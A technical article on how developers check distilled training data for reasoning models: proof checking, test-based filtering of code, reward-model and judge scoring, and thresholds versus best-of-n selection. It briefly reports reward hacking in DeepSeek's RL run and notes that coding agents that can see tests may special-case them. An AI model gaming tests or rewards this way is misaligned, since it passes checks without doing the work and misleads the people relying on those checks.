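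The other option is a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language in which both the theorem and its proof are code. A small, trusted program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, so a proof that passes is a proof of the theorem as written. The weak point is then the translation of the original problem into Lean, which is often done by another model. If the translation drops a condition or makes the claim trivial, a valid proof will prove a different statement from the one intended.

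Lean also checks only the code. If the teacher writes an English explanation and then a Lean proof, the proof can pass even if the explanation contains a false step, just as a right answer can follow from wrong reasoning. A developer can avoid this by training the student on the Lean code alone, but the student then learns to write Lean, which is of limited use to someone who wants an argument in English.

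## OpenCodeReasoning: checking programs by running tests

Two correct programs for the same problem can share almost no text, so comparing a program with a stored solution is of little use. Developers instead run the program and check its output. This check seemed to do harm in OpenCodeReasoning, a dataset that NVIDIA released in April 2025. A student model trained on programs that passed their tests performed worse than one trained on programs that failed them.

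The dataset covers competitive programming, in which contestants write short programs under strict limits on time and memory. For *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) gathered 28,904 questions from public collections and had DeepSeek-R1 write Python solutions, usually many per question. After cleaning, they had 736,712 samples. They required each response to have a reasoning trace followed by a separate block of code, dropped responses with code inside the reasoning, and used a parser to confirm that the code had valid syntax, but they did not require the programs to work.

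The students still did well on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on the full dataset solved 61.8% of the problems, close to the teacher's 65.6%. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 59.4%, while DeepSeek's own student of that size, trained on data filtered by rejection sampling, scored 51.3%. DeepSeek's data covered many subjects besides programming, so this comparison is not a fair test of filtering.

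### How a test check works

A test pairs an input with the output that a correct program should print. The checking software extracts the code from the teacher's response and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a broken or malicious program can't damage anything. It supplies the input, stops the program if it exceeds the time or memory limit, and compares the output with the expected one. In the standard recipe, described in *Personalised Distillation* (2023), developers keep a program only if it passes every test for its problem.

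Tests usually compare a program's output with the stored output as strings, ignoring spaces at the ends of lines. This fails when a problem has several correct outputs. If the task is to order jobs so that each comes after the jobs it depends on, there may be thousands of valid orders, and the stored output is only one of them. Such problems need a checker, a small program that tests whether the output meets the requirements. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that 25.4% of the problems in their collection needed one.

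Tests come from three places. Public tests are the examples in the problem statement. Private tests are the hidden ones a contest site uses for scoring, where dataset developers have managed to collect them. Generated tests are new inputs that dataset developers create, with expected outputs from a solution they know to be correct. Private tests are hard to get in full. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced the widely used CodeContests dataset, the site Codeforces does not fully display tests longer than about 400 characters. The missing tests are therefore the large ones, which catch slow programs.

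The pass rate depends heavily on which tests are used. When Ahmad's team scored DeepSeek-R1 on the CodeContests benchmark, 61.9% of its programs passed the public tests, 44.3% passed the generated tests and 38.4% passed the private tests. Only 26.2% passed all of them, so more than half of the programs that passed the public tests failed at least one other test.

Running tests also takes time. The CodeContests problems in OpenCodeReasoning have an average of 192.7 generated tests each, so fully testing 445,618 programs would take about 86 million runs. The developers capped tests at 50 per problem, which reduced the total to at most about 22 million.

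### Why the passing programs made a worse student

Ahmad and colleagues checked whether a test filter would have helped by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct three times: on all 445,618 of those samples, on the 151,251 that passed, and on an equal number that failed.

| Training data | Samples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.59% |
| Passing samples | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.34% |
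| Failing samples | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.53% |

Filtering lowered the student's LiveCodeBench score by 7.1 points, but it also removed two thirds of the data. More data does help here. When the developers scaled the dataset from 25,000 to 736,712 samples, the student's score was still rising at the end. But size can't explain most of the drop, because a student trained on the failing set, which is just as small, scored 52.3%.

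The comparison used equal numbers of passing and failing samples but didn't control for difficulty. The failing samples came from harder questions, as expected, since those are the ones R1 gets wrong. R1 also writes much longer traces for hard problems than for easy ones, so the failing set probably contained more text for the same number of samples. The student may have learned more from the failing set, despite its errors, because the problems were harder and the reasoning was longer. On CodeContests, the results for the two sets differed by only 0.19 points, so the surprising result depends on one benchmark.

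Isolating the effect of correctness requires passing and failing traces for the same questions. He et al. ran such an experiment, though with traces from the model being trained rather than from a stronger teacher. They sampled five solutions per question from Qwen3-4B and picked 4,989 questions with at least one passing and one failing solution. From these they built a "good" set with one passing trace per question, a "bad" set with one failing trace per question, and a random set chosen without regard to test results. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on each set and tested the resulting models on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

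| Training data | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Failing traces | 34.00% | 54.92% |
| Random traces | 32.75% | 57.14% |
| Passing traces | 36.00% | 60.00% |

With the questions held fixed, passing traces beat failing ones on both measures, the reverse of the OpenCodeReasoning result, but the evidence is weak. The 2-point gap on single attempts is about two of the 105 problems, and the random set, which mixes passing and failing traces, scored below both other sets when it should have scored between them. The results for ten attempts are in the expected order, with passing traces 5 points ahead of failing ones. All three sets, including the passing traces, lowered the single-attempt score.

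Training on unchecked programs can also improve a model for reasons unrelated to the programs' correctness. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had six models each write one solution per problem for about 10,000 problems, then fine-tuned each model on its own solutions without running any of them. They removed only empty responses and one-line stubs. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 42.4% to 55.3%, and the other five models improved too, though some by only 2 or 3 points.

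Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to a change in how the model chooses tokens. At some points in a program only one continuation makes sense, while at others several approaches are reasonable. They argue that training on samples drawn with unlikely tokens cut off makes the model more reliable where there is one sensible continuation, without removing its options where there are several. This kind of gain doesn't require correct programs, so improvements after SFT may not all come from the quality of the solutions, though a filter might still have helped.

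The OpenCodeReasoning experiment is weak evidence that wrong programs are good training data, because it can't separate the value of those programs from the difficulty of the questions. Experiments in mathematics have also found value in traces with wrong answers. The OpenCodeReasoning experiment is much better evidence that a test filter can damage a dataset by changing which problems are in it.

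### How the filter favours easy problems

Even with perfect tests, filtering can skew the data heavily toward easy problems. Suppose the teacher writes one program per problem, and 90% of its programs pass on easy problems but only 10% pass on hard ones. If the original set has equal numbers of easy and hard problems, 90% of the programs kept after filtering will be for easy problems.

Sampling more programs per problem keeps more hard problems in the dataset, but doesn't necessarily raise their share of the samples. With sixteen attempts at each problem, the chance that at least one program for a hard problem passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. But an easy problem has on average 14.4 passing programs and a hard one 1.6, so if the developer keeps every program that passes, 90% of the samples are still for easy problems. Keeping only one passing program per problem would raise the hard problems'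 share to about 45%.

The 81% figure is also correct only if every hard problem has the same pass rate. If the teacher solves half of the hard problems 20% of the time and the other half never, the average is still 10%, but sixteen attempts keep only about 49% of them. Real collections contain problems that a model fails on every attempt. *Projected Distillation* (2026) describes a search for mathematics problems on which all sixteen of a model's samples are wrong. On the MATH benchmark, the search found 1,991 for Qwen3-8B and 4,046 for the weaker OLMo-2-7B. On the easier GSM8K, only 1.63% of the training problems met the criterion for Qwen3-8B. The number of problems a filter removes entirely therefore depends on both the collection and the model.

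One remedy is difficulty-aware sampling, which gives hard problems more attempts. The best-documented version comes from mathematics. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) first measured the bias in MetaMathQA, a popular dataset built by rejection sampling. The hardest level had the most problems in the original MATH training set, but it supplied only 10.5% of the new samples, and 51.1% of its problems had none.

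They then tried two sampling rules. Under Uniform, the teacher attempts each problem until it has 40 correct solutions. Under Prop2Diff, the target rises with the problem's failure rate, up to 192 correct solutions for the hardest problems, to favour harder problems deliberately. Both rules need a cap on attempts, since the teacher would otherwise never stop attempting a problem it can't solve. With about 590,000 samples in each case, students trained under either rule outperformed students trained on data from ordinary rejection sampling.

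Keeping only solutions that pass the tests requires extra computation. To collect four passing solutions, the teacher in the example above needs between four and five attempts at an easy problem and 40 at a hard one. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) saves computation on easy problems by starting with 2 attempts at every problem and moving on to 10 and then 100 only for those that remain difficult.

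OpenCodeReasoning's developers used a rougher version. After an early round, they noticed that R1 had produced far more correct solutions to easy and medium problems than to hard ones, so they selected about 4,500 hard questions from CodeContests and generated more solutions to those. They did not then filter the solutions by test results, because they prioritized variety of questions over correctness of solutions. A developer could reasonably pursue both by filtering solutions to problems that the teacher sometimes solves, capping the number of solutions per problem, and deciding separately what to do with problems that have no passing solution, although the experiment did not test that combination.

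### OpenCodeInstruct: a small gain over random selection

The same NVIDIA group got a more conventional result from another dataset that month. *OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek et al., 2025) describes 5 million Python tasks that language models wrote, mostly using ordinary GitHub code as seeds. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct wrote the solutions, without long reasoning traces. The same model then wrote ten tests for each task and graded each solution from 1 to 5 on whether it met the requirements, was logically correct and handled unusual inputs.

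The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four selections of 500,000 samples and tested it on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short programming tasks. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions of these benchmarks with many more tests.

| Selection | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.9% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 70.1% |
| Failed all tests | 80.0% | 75.3% | 80.1% | 69.8% |
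| Passed all tests | 83.1% | 78.4% | 81.4% | 70.4% |
| Top score from the judge | 84.8% | 80.5% | 82.3% | 71.4% |

Models fine-tuned on passing samples scored about 3 points higher than those fine-tuned on failing samples on both versions of HumanEval, and the gap was smaller on MBPP. They scored 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than models fine-tuned on the random selection. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so one problem is worth 0.6 points, and a gain that small could easily be chance.

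Ahmad and colleagues attribute the small gain over random selection to a loss of diversity. Their filter removes a task along with its failing solution instead of choosing among several solutions to the same task, so it also discards tasks whose solution was fine but whose tests were faulty. A simpler explanation is at least as good: most of the randomly selected samples would have passed anyway, so the filter had little to remove. The random selection had an average pass rate of 72.4%. Averaged over the four columns, training on failing samples gave a score of 76.3%, and training on passing ones gave 78.3%. A mixture in those proportions should score about 77.8%, and the random selection scored just under 78%.

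In OpenCodeReasoning, by contrast, only a third of the samples passed, and the CodeContests questions vary widely in difficulty. The filter therefore removed far more samples, mostly for hard problems. The two results are compatible because a test filter changes the mix of problems more when the teacher is wrong more often.

The judge's selection did best even though 22.6% of its test outcomes were failures, which suggests that many of those failures came from faulty tests. The solutions' pass rates clustered at 0% and 100%. The developers attribute many of the complete failures to incorrect tests or to programs that could not run, for instance because of timeouts. They attribute many of the complete passes to the model's tendency to be consistent with itself. A model that misreads a task when writing the solution is likely to misread it in the same way when writing the tests.

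### Weak tests and faulty tests

Suppose a program must read a number n, followed by n integers, and print the largest integer. The teacher's program starts with a running maximum of 0 and replaces it whenever it reads a larger number. It correctly prints 9 for the integers 4, 9, 2, and it works for any list that includes a positive number. For −5, −2, −9, it prints 0 instead of −2. If no test contains only negative numbers, the program passes the check and the student learns the mistake.

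Suppose the first line of a generated test gives the number of integers as four, but only three follow. The problem doesn't allow this input. The known solution that produced the expected output may have ignored the missing number, but a correct Python program that tries to read four will crash, and the check will reject it. Adding more tests of the same quality doesn't fix both these false negatives and the false positives that weak tests cause.

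Because a program must pass every test, small flaws in the tests add up. If each test has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct program, independently of the others, 61% of correct programs pass 50 tests and only 14% pass 193. If each test has a 2% chance of exposing a certain bug, a program with that bug passes 50 tests 36% of the time and 193 tests 2% of the time. OpenCodeReasoning's cap of 50 tests therefore let through more incorrect programs but also rejected fewer correct ones. In practice the errors are not independent, because flaws tend to affect all of the tests for a problem.

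Speed is the hardest property to test. In an example from He et al., a player starts anywhere in a row of up to 100,000 squares of different heights and moves right as long as the next square is no higher. The program must find the longest possible run. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote a program that counts the moves possible from every starting square, which gives the right answers but can be very slow.

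Small tests don't reveal this, and neither do large random ones, because in a random row a higher square soon appears and each walk ends after a step or two. The program times out only on a row that descends all the way, where it takes about 5 billion steps. Such errors are common in machine-written code. Of the wrong programs from the three models He's team tested, 30.0% failed because they exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9% of wrong human submissions. Whether such a program is bad training data depends on the purpose, since it fails under contest rules but its reasoning about what to compute is sound.

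The team also measured precision, which is how often a program that passes the tests is correct. They collected programs from several models for 1,253 contest problems and compared the verdicts of three sets of tests with those of official tests or the contest site. Two of the sets come from older datasets, TACO and CodeContests, and the third is the team's own HardTests. For about half of the problems, the team had to rebuild the CodeContests tests from the published method. The table gives the precision for a weak model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and a stronger one, GPT-4o.

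| Tests | Weak model, easiest problems | Weak model, hardest problems | GPT-4o, easiest problems | GPT-4o, hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 96% | 18% | 99.8% | 63% |
| CodeContests | 93% | 11% | 99.5% | 58% |
| HardTests | 95% | 56% | 99.2% | 82% |

On easy problems, all three sets of tests are good enough. On hard problems, about nine in ten of the weak model's programs that pass the CodeContests tests are wrong. The same tests are much more precise for GPT-4o because more of its programs are correct. A developer who gives hard problems extra attempts therefore collects more samples where the tests are least reliable.

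The older CodeContests paper reports a much better false positive rate of 4%, but that figure doesn't apply to the training portion, which OpenCodeReasoning used. The rate fell from 62% partly because existing inputs were mutated to make new ones, and partly because problems with too few tests were dropped, which was done only in the validation and test portions.

Mutation also produced many of the faulty tests. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote programs to check whether the generated inputs obeyed the rules of their problems, and only 67.1% of 1.18 million did. *CodeHacker* (2026) reports 71.41% for a sample of 2,000 problems. When Wang's team ran 1.72 million human submissions with known verdicts, the CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the correct ones on more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems. The causes were invalid inputs and the lack of checkers for problems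 with several right answers.

This further complicates the OpenCodeReasoning result, since its verdicts came from CodeContests tests. Some of the "failing" programs were probably correct, though it is hard to say how many, and the student trained on them may have done well partly for that reason. He and colleagues found that CodeContests tests accepted 86% of correct human submissions on 800 Codeforces problems, which is hard to reconcile with Wang's figure unless the two samples of problems were very different or the teams compared outputs differently. Ahmad's team also describes its failing samples as having failed all tests. If that means every test, the samples would not include a correct program that failed only on one invalid input, but they could still include a correct program for a problem without a checker.

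### Tests written by models

Because private tests are scarce, most new tests come from language models. The simplest method is to ask a model for inputs directly, as in TACO. These inputs may break the problem's rules, and the model can't write out a graph with a million points. Wang and colleagues instead had the model write a short program that generates inputs, from tiny cases to enormous ones.

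A second model-written program, the validator, checks each input against the rules in the problem statement and reports violations so the model can correct the generator. The validator has to accept the sample inputs from the statement. This test catches most coding errors in the validator, but nothing catches a rule the model overlooked when writing it. For each problem, the model also writes a checker that can recognise different correct outputs.

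The quality of the tests mattered more than their number. The new tests averaged only 25 per problem, a quarter as many as CodeContests, yet over 80% more problems had tests that passed at least 90% of correct submissions and failed at least 90% of incorrect ones. *AetherCode* (2025) similarly notes that large numbers of random inputs can all miss the same special case. Experts refined its tests until the tests correctly classified every solution in its collection. That is a strong result for a benchmark, but expert review of tens of thousands of training problems would be very expensive, and a new kind of mistake could still get through.

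HardTests targets likely mistakes directly. The model first describes flawed solutions to the problem, such as trying every possibility, and then writes a program that generates inputs on which they would fail. A descending row is one such input in the squares problem. To get the expected outputs, the developers ran up to eight human-written solutions and required two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. With GPT-4o, this cost about $0.23 per problem.

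Newer tests are better but still far from perfect. *CodeContests-O* (2026) revises tests based on which known solutions they misclassify. Its tests accept 89.37% of correct programs and reject 90.89% of wrong ones, whereas the original CodeContests tests reject 81.52% of wrong ones. If a teacher is right 30% of the time and both sets of tests accept 89% of its correct programs, this improvement would raise the share of kept programs that are correct from 67% to 81%.

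All of these methods need solutions known to be correct, which invented problems, like those in OpenCodeInstruct, don't have. He et al. proposed asking a model for the slowest and most obvious solution, which is easier to get right than an efficient one, and using it to compute the expected outputs for small inputs. A program's speed is then tested on one very large input, and it passes if it finishes in time, whatever it prints. Using the slow solution reduces the risk that the tests and the teacher's solution share a mistake, because the two solutions use different methods, but it doesn't help if the model misunderstood the problem both times.

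Developers still filter by tests in 2026, often alongside other checks. In *Semantic Flow Regularization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) kept about 380,000 reasoning samples from rStar-Coder, another large programming dataset, using only those marked as verified and passed. From OpenCodeInstruct they kept about 500,000 samples that passed every test and received high scores from the judge. Requiring both makes sense if the tests and the judge make different errors, but in OpenCodeInstruct the same model wrote the tests and gave the scores.

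Tests can also check the work of software agents, models that search a code repository, edit files and run commands over many steps. The developer runs the repository's tests on the final version and keeps the whole record of the agent's actions if the tests for the requested change pass and the older tests still pass. Existing test suites are rarely complete, and an agent that can see the tests may write code that special-cases them. The tests also check only the final version, so a record that passes can contain many failed commands and wrong guesses. SFT trains the student on those steps too unless the developer masks them.

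## AM-DeepSeek-R1-Distilled: scoring open-ended answers with a reward model

Open-ended tasks, such as giving career advice or writing an essay, have no reference answer and can't be checked with test cases. Developers still want them in the training data so that the student model learns to hold a conversation as well as solve equations. They usually check the responses with a reward model, a model trained to give each response a numerical quality score. AM-DeepSeek-R1-Distilled, a dataset of 1.4 million examples that the AM team released in March 2025, used one for tasks that had neither reference answers nor tests.

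### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is normally a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair with a label for the better response. The label can come from a person, a rule or another model. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the two scores into the probability that response A is the better one:

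P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Training lowers the following loss, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, give for a single pair:

L = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

Suppose someone asks whether to take a job in another city, and the reward model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5. The formula gives A a 73% chance of being better. If A is labelled as better, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap slightly. If B is labelled as better, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction, almost three times as strongly (0.73 against 0.27).

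Adding 10 to both scores would not change the loss, because it depends only on the gap between them. So job advice and a limerick that both score 1.5 may not be equally good. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative for data with absolute ratings, in which the model learns to predict each rating by minimising the squared error. This puts scores on a common scale, but the scale is only as consistent as the people or models that gave the ratings.

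### DeepSeek's helpfulness model

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward model for helpfulness. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the data by judging each pair of responses four times, with the order assigned at random because judges tend to favour one position. The developers averaged the four judgments and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, which left 66,000 pairs.

They also made sure that the chosen and rejected responses had comparable lengths across the dataset, which keeps a model from using length as a shortcut to predict the labels. If the longer response had been chosen in 70% of the pairs, a model that always picked the longer one would match 70% of the labels.

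The helpfulness model scores only the final summary that the user sees, not the reasoning before it. DeepSeek used it for reinforcement learning, not for filtering the SFT data.

Even in reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used preference scores in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. With more steps using these scores, the model began to exploit flaws in the reward model (reward hacking). In one published run, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

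### What the AM team did

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the AM dataset in *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training*. They copied about 500,000 entries, including the responses, from earlier open datasets. For the other 900,000, they took prompts from open datasets and had DeepSeek-R1 write new responses. They checked mathematics against reference answers and code against tests, and scored other responses in two ways.

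One score came from Decision-Tree-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that rates a response on correctness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The other came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model. The team chose a threshold based on the distribution of scores and removed the responses below it. They also used separate rules to remove responses with the wrong format or too much repetition.

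Zhao and colleagues don't report the threshold, the share of responses it removed, or how they combined the scores. The last omission matters most because the filter would have favoured long answers if verbosity counted as a merit and short ones if it counted as a fault.

A threshold set from the score distribution is also relative to the batch. If it removes the lowest-scoring fifth, it removes the same share of responses whether the teacher is good or bad. This is a reasonable way to remove broken or irrelevant output, but it can't show that the remaining responses are good.

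Both scorers saw only the answer, not the reasoning. This makes sense because reward models mostly learn from finished answers, and R1's reasoning is full of false starts and corrections. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models become less accurate on unfamiliar subjects, difficulty levels and formats of reasoning, so a score for the whole text might be unreliable. But SFT trains the student on the reasoning too. If R1 invents a fact about the city's housing market and still gives sensible advice, the answer gets a high score and the student learns to reproduce the invented fact.

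The team's 32-billion-parameter student averaged 73.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 71.6% for DeepSeek's student of the same size. This is weak evidence for the reward filter because the benchmarks cover mathematics, multiple-choice science and programming, and none measures the quality of essays or advice. The AM dataset is also much larger than DeepSeek's, and the team did not train a comparison student on data selected without the reward filter.

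Zhao and colleagues call the verification rigorous in their abstract, but they write in the limitations section that the responses "have not been rigorously verified". The second description is more accurate for the open-ended part of the dataset.

### DeepDistill's thresholds

The AM team disclosed more about its thresholds for another dataset that year. In *DeepDistill*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) started with 3.34 million prompts. Three models, including R1, answered each prompt four times, producing about 40 million responses in total. The training experiments used only R1's responses.

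| Type of task | Score | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Right or wrong, from Math-Verify and a model | Above 0.99 |
| Code | Share of up to ten tests passed | Above 0.99 |
| Following instructions | Share of stated constraints met | Above 0.99 |
| Science | Similarity to the reference, from 0 to 5, judged by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Above 4.99 |
| Conversation and other | Reward model score from 0 to 1 | Above 0.7 |

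The science threshold in effect requires full marks from a 7-billion-parameter judge. How strict it is in practice depends on how readily that judge gives a 5.

For conversation, the developers used the same reward model as in the AM dataset but dropped the complexity and verbosity scores. They added the scores for coherence, correctness and helpfulness, each from 0 to 4, and divided the sum by 12. A response needs more than 8.4 of the 12 points to pass, so one with 4 for coherence, 4 for helpfulness and 0.5 for correctness would be kept. Such responses are probably rare because the three scores are likely to be correlated, but a separate minimum for correctness would have excluded them.

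A prompt's pass rate is the share of its four attempts that pass. This is a coarse measure, because even if R1's true chance of passing is 50%, all four attempts will pass or all four will fail one time in eight.

To choose prompts, Tian and colleagues first discarded those with no passing attempt. For each remaining prompt, they divided the standard deviation of the four scores by the mean, a ratio called the coefficient of variation. If three mathematics attempts are right and one is wrong, the ratio is 0.58, so the team counts the prompt as challenging and keeps the three correct responses. If all four are right, the ratio is 0, and the team discards the prompt as too easy.

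This scheme doesn't suit conversation very well. Four decent replies might score 0.75, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.77, which gives a ratio of only 0.02. Nearly every chat prompt would look easy under the limit used for mathematics. The developers therefore set a different limit for each category and kept a random half of the "easy" conversational prompts.

The 32-billion-parameter student trained on AM-DeepSeek-R1-Distilled scored 75.8% on AIME 2024, 3.2 points above DeepSeek's own student. As before, there was no student trained without the reward threshold for comparison, and the benchmarks covered mathematics, science and code.

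### A threshold and the best of n

AM and DeepDistill used thresholds. The other common method is best-of-n sampling, which takes n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. *Llama 2* (2023), which predates distillation from reasoning models, describes fine-tuning on responses chosen this way, with a reward model providing the scores.

An example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the difference using five prompts with four responses each.

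| Prompt | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With four responses to each of five prompts, best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt, and these score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.65 also keeps five responses, but two of them answer prompt 3 and none answers prompt 5. Unlike a threshold, best-of-n preserves the mix of prompts, but it keeps one response to a prompt even when all four are bad, whereas a threshold can reject them all.

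The change can be large when one threshold covers several kinds of task. Suppose scores average 0.75 for advice and 0.65 for fiction, and both are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. A threshold of 0.70 keeps 84% of the advice and 16% of the fiction. The teacher may be worse at fiction, or the reward model may score fiction lower than advice of equal quality, in which case the student sees very little fiction for no good reason.

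DeepDistill at first avoided much of this problem by setting separate thresholds. But for a second stage of training on about 200,000 harder examples, Tian and colleagues describe a single threshold of 0.99 for all categories. Any correct mathematics answer meets that threshold, while a conversational reply would need 11.9 of 12 points from the reward model. A science answer would need only 1 point if its score still ran from 0 to 5. The developers may have rescaled the science scores, though they don't mention it.

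A better default would be to keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt unless its score is very low for that type of task. This retains most prompts and removes those with no good response.

### OpenR1's comparison with random choice

To test whether a reward model helps, a developer can train one student on responses the model selects and another on the same number of randomly chosen responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends this control for both best-of-n selection and score thresholds. If the first student doesn't do better than the second, the scores aren't providing useful information.

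Hugging Face ran such a comparison for OpenR1-Math. When a problem had more than one correct solution, the developers removed the thinking text from each and gave the problem and the remaining answer to Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, a large reward model for mathematics. They then trained a student on the highest-ranked solutions. That student did no better than one trained on randomly chosen correct solutions, although they published no scores for this test.

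The null result probably has several causes. The correctness filter had already removed wrong solutions, which a mathematical reward model should be good at detecting. Most problems had only two solutions, so there was little to choose from. The reward model also ranked the short final answers, while the student trained mainly on the long reasoning. Hugging Face suggested including the reasoning in future tests, and other developers have built reward models that score its individual steps.

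OpenCodeInstruct gives some evidence in the other direction, since training on judge-selected samples scored 1.9 points higher on HumanEval than training on random ones. Its judge had many faulty programs to reject. Both experiments used tasks with checkable answers, so neither supports the claim that reward filtering improves a student's advice or essays. The results for AM and DeepDistill don't support it either.

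### What reward models miss

RewardBench 2 gives a reward model four responses to a prompt, only one of them acceptable, and measures how often the model scores that one highest. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Malik and colleagues took most of the prompts from unpublished chatbot conversations. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The table shows results for two specialised models and two general-purpose ones, all from 2025.

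| Accuracy | Staying on topic | Safety | Factuality | Mathematics | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 97% | 85% | 78% | 66% |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 97% | 91% | 87% | 73% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 88% | 76% | 90% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86% | 90% | 83% | 75% | 42% |

The specialised models are excellent at detecting off-topic answers but much worse at detecting false ones. Even when an accurate response is available, the Skywork model scores an inaccurate one higher about 15% of the time. A filter built on such a model will remove most irrelevant text but let through a fair number of well-written false answers.

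The factuality figures may even overstate how well reward models detect errors. To create the false responses, Malik and colleagues partly relied on a model instructed to make subtle mistakes. They kept an item only if two language models agreed on its accuracy, so an error that both models missed can't appear in the test as an error.

RewardBench 2 also tests reward models on questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one and give the right answers similar scores. Top models scored between 67 and 91 on this part. If a reward model arbitrarily scored "red" higher than the other right answers, best-of-n filtering would fill the training set with that answer.

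The best-known arbitrary preference is for longer answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that strong language models used as judges favour long responses and responses that resemble their own. Smaller models may be more prone to favouring length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length, and that correcting for length did not eliminate overoptimization. Those models learned directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so the results are only indirect evidence about the 7- and 8-billion-parameter scorers in the AM pipeline.

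Even a modest correlation between score and length makes the kept responses longer. Suppose the correlation is 0.3, response lengths have a standard deviation of 200 words, and a developer keeps the top-scoring half. If the scores are normally distributed, the kept responses will average about 48 words more than the full set. The student will learn to write at that length whether or not the extra words improve the answers.

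### Judges and rubrics

Developers can also prompt a language model to judge answers, as the AM team did for its second score. Liu and colleagues found that a judge that writes a critique before scoring typically chooses better than a scorer built on the same model that outputs only a number. They also found that a judge's accuracy closely follows its own reasoning ability, at least in mathematics and coding. A 7-billion-parameter judge is therefore a questionable choice for scoring answers from a teacher as strong as R1.

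A rubric makes the judge's task more specific by listing the criteria for a good answer. For the question about the job offer, the criteria might be that the answer compares living costs, considers the person's family, and doesn't invent facts about the employer. The judge decides each criterion separately, and the score is the share of criteria met. This makes a low score easier to understand, and a long, polished answer that ignores the question is less likely to pass.

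A program can't tell whether advice is sound, but it can check some criteria without a judge, such as a word count or whether a text avoids the letter u. For instruction-following tasks, DeepDistill used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to write additional constraints for each prompt in a form that a program could check, and a response had to satisfy all of them. Malik and colleagues likewise labelled their precise-instruction items with programs. Since the reward models in the table were right only 42–66% of the time on those items, a developer should use a program wherever a constraint allows it.

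For the safety part of RewardBench 2, the researchers gave GPT-4o a different rubric for each category of request, then checked every example by hand. Manual checking is hard to do for a million training examples, and without it, the judge's weaknesses still affect rubric-based scores. A judge that can't recognize a false claim will mark "contains no factual errors" as satisfied, and if a model also wrote the rubric, anything it left out goes unchecked.

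### Selection pressure

The more selectively a developer filters responses by an imperfect score, the more the score overstates the quality of those kept. Suppose a score is the sum of a response's true quality and a random error, both normally distributed with the same spread. On average, half of the highest-scoring response's lead over the mean score is then error. Choosing the highest-scoring of 4 responses raises quality by an average of 0.73 standard deviations, and the score overstates quality by the same amount. With 16 responses, both figures rise to 1.25.

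Researchers measure the strength of selection by its KL divergence, which expresses how far the selected responses have moved from the model's ordinary output. For best-of-n, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the conventional formula

K = log n − (n − 1)/n

They also prove that if true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no selection method can raise its average by more than σ√(2K).

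| Responses per prompt | K | Maximum gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | 4.00 |

The corresponding figure for a threshold that keeps a share p of all responses is log(1/p). Removing the lowest-scoring fifth gives 0.22, about the same as choosing the better of two responses, and keeping the top tenth gives 2.3. When a threshold covers many prompts, part of the selection changes which prompts remain, so less of it improves the responses themselves.

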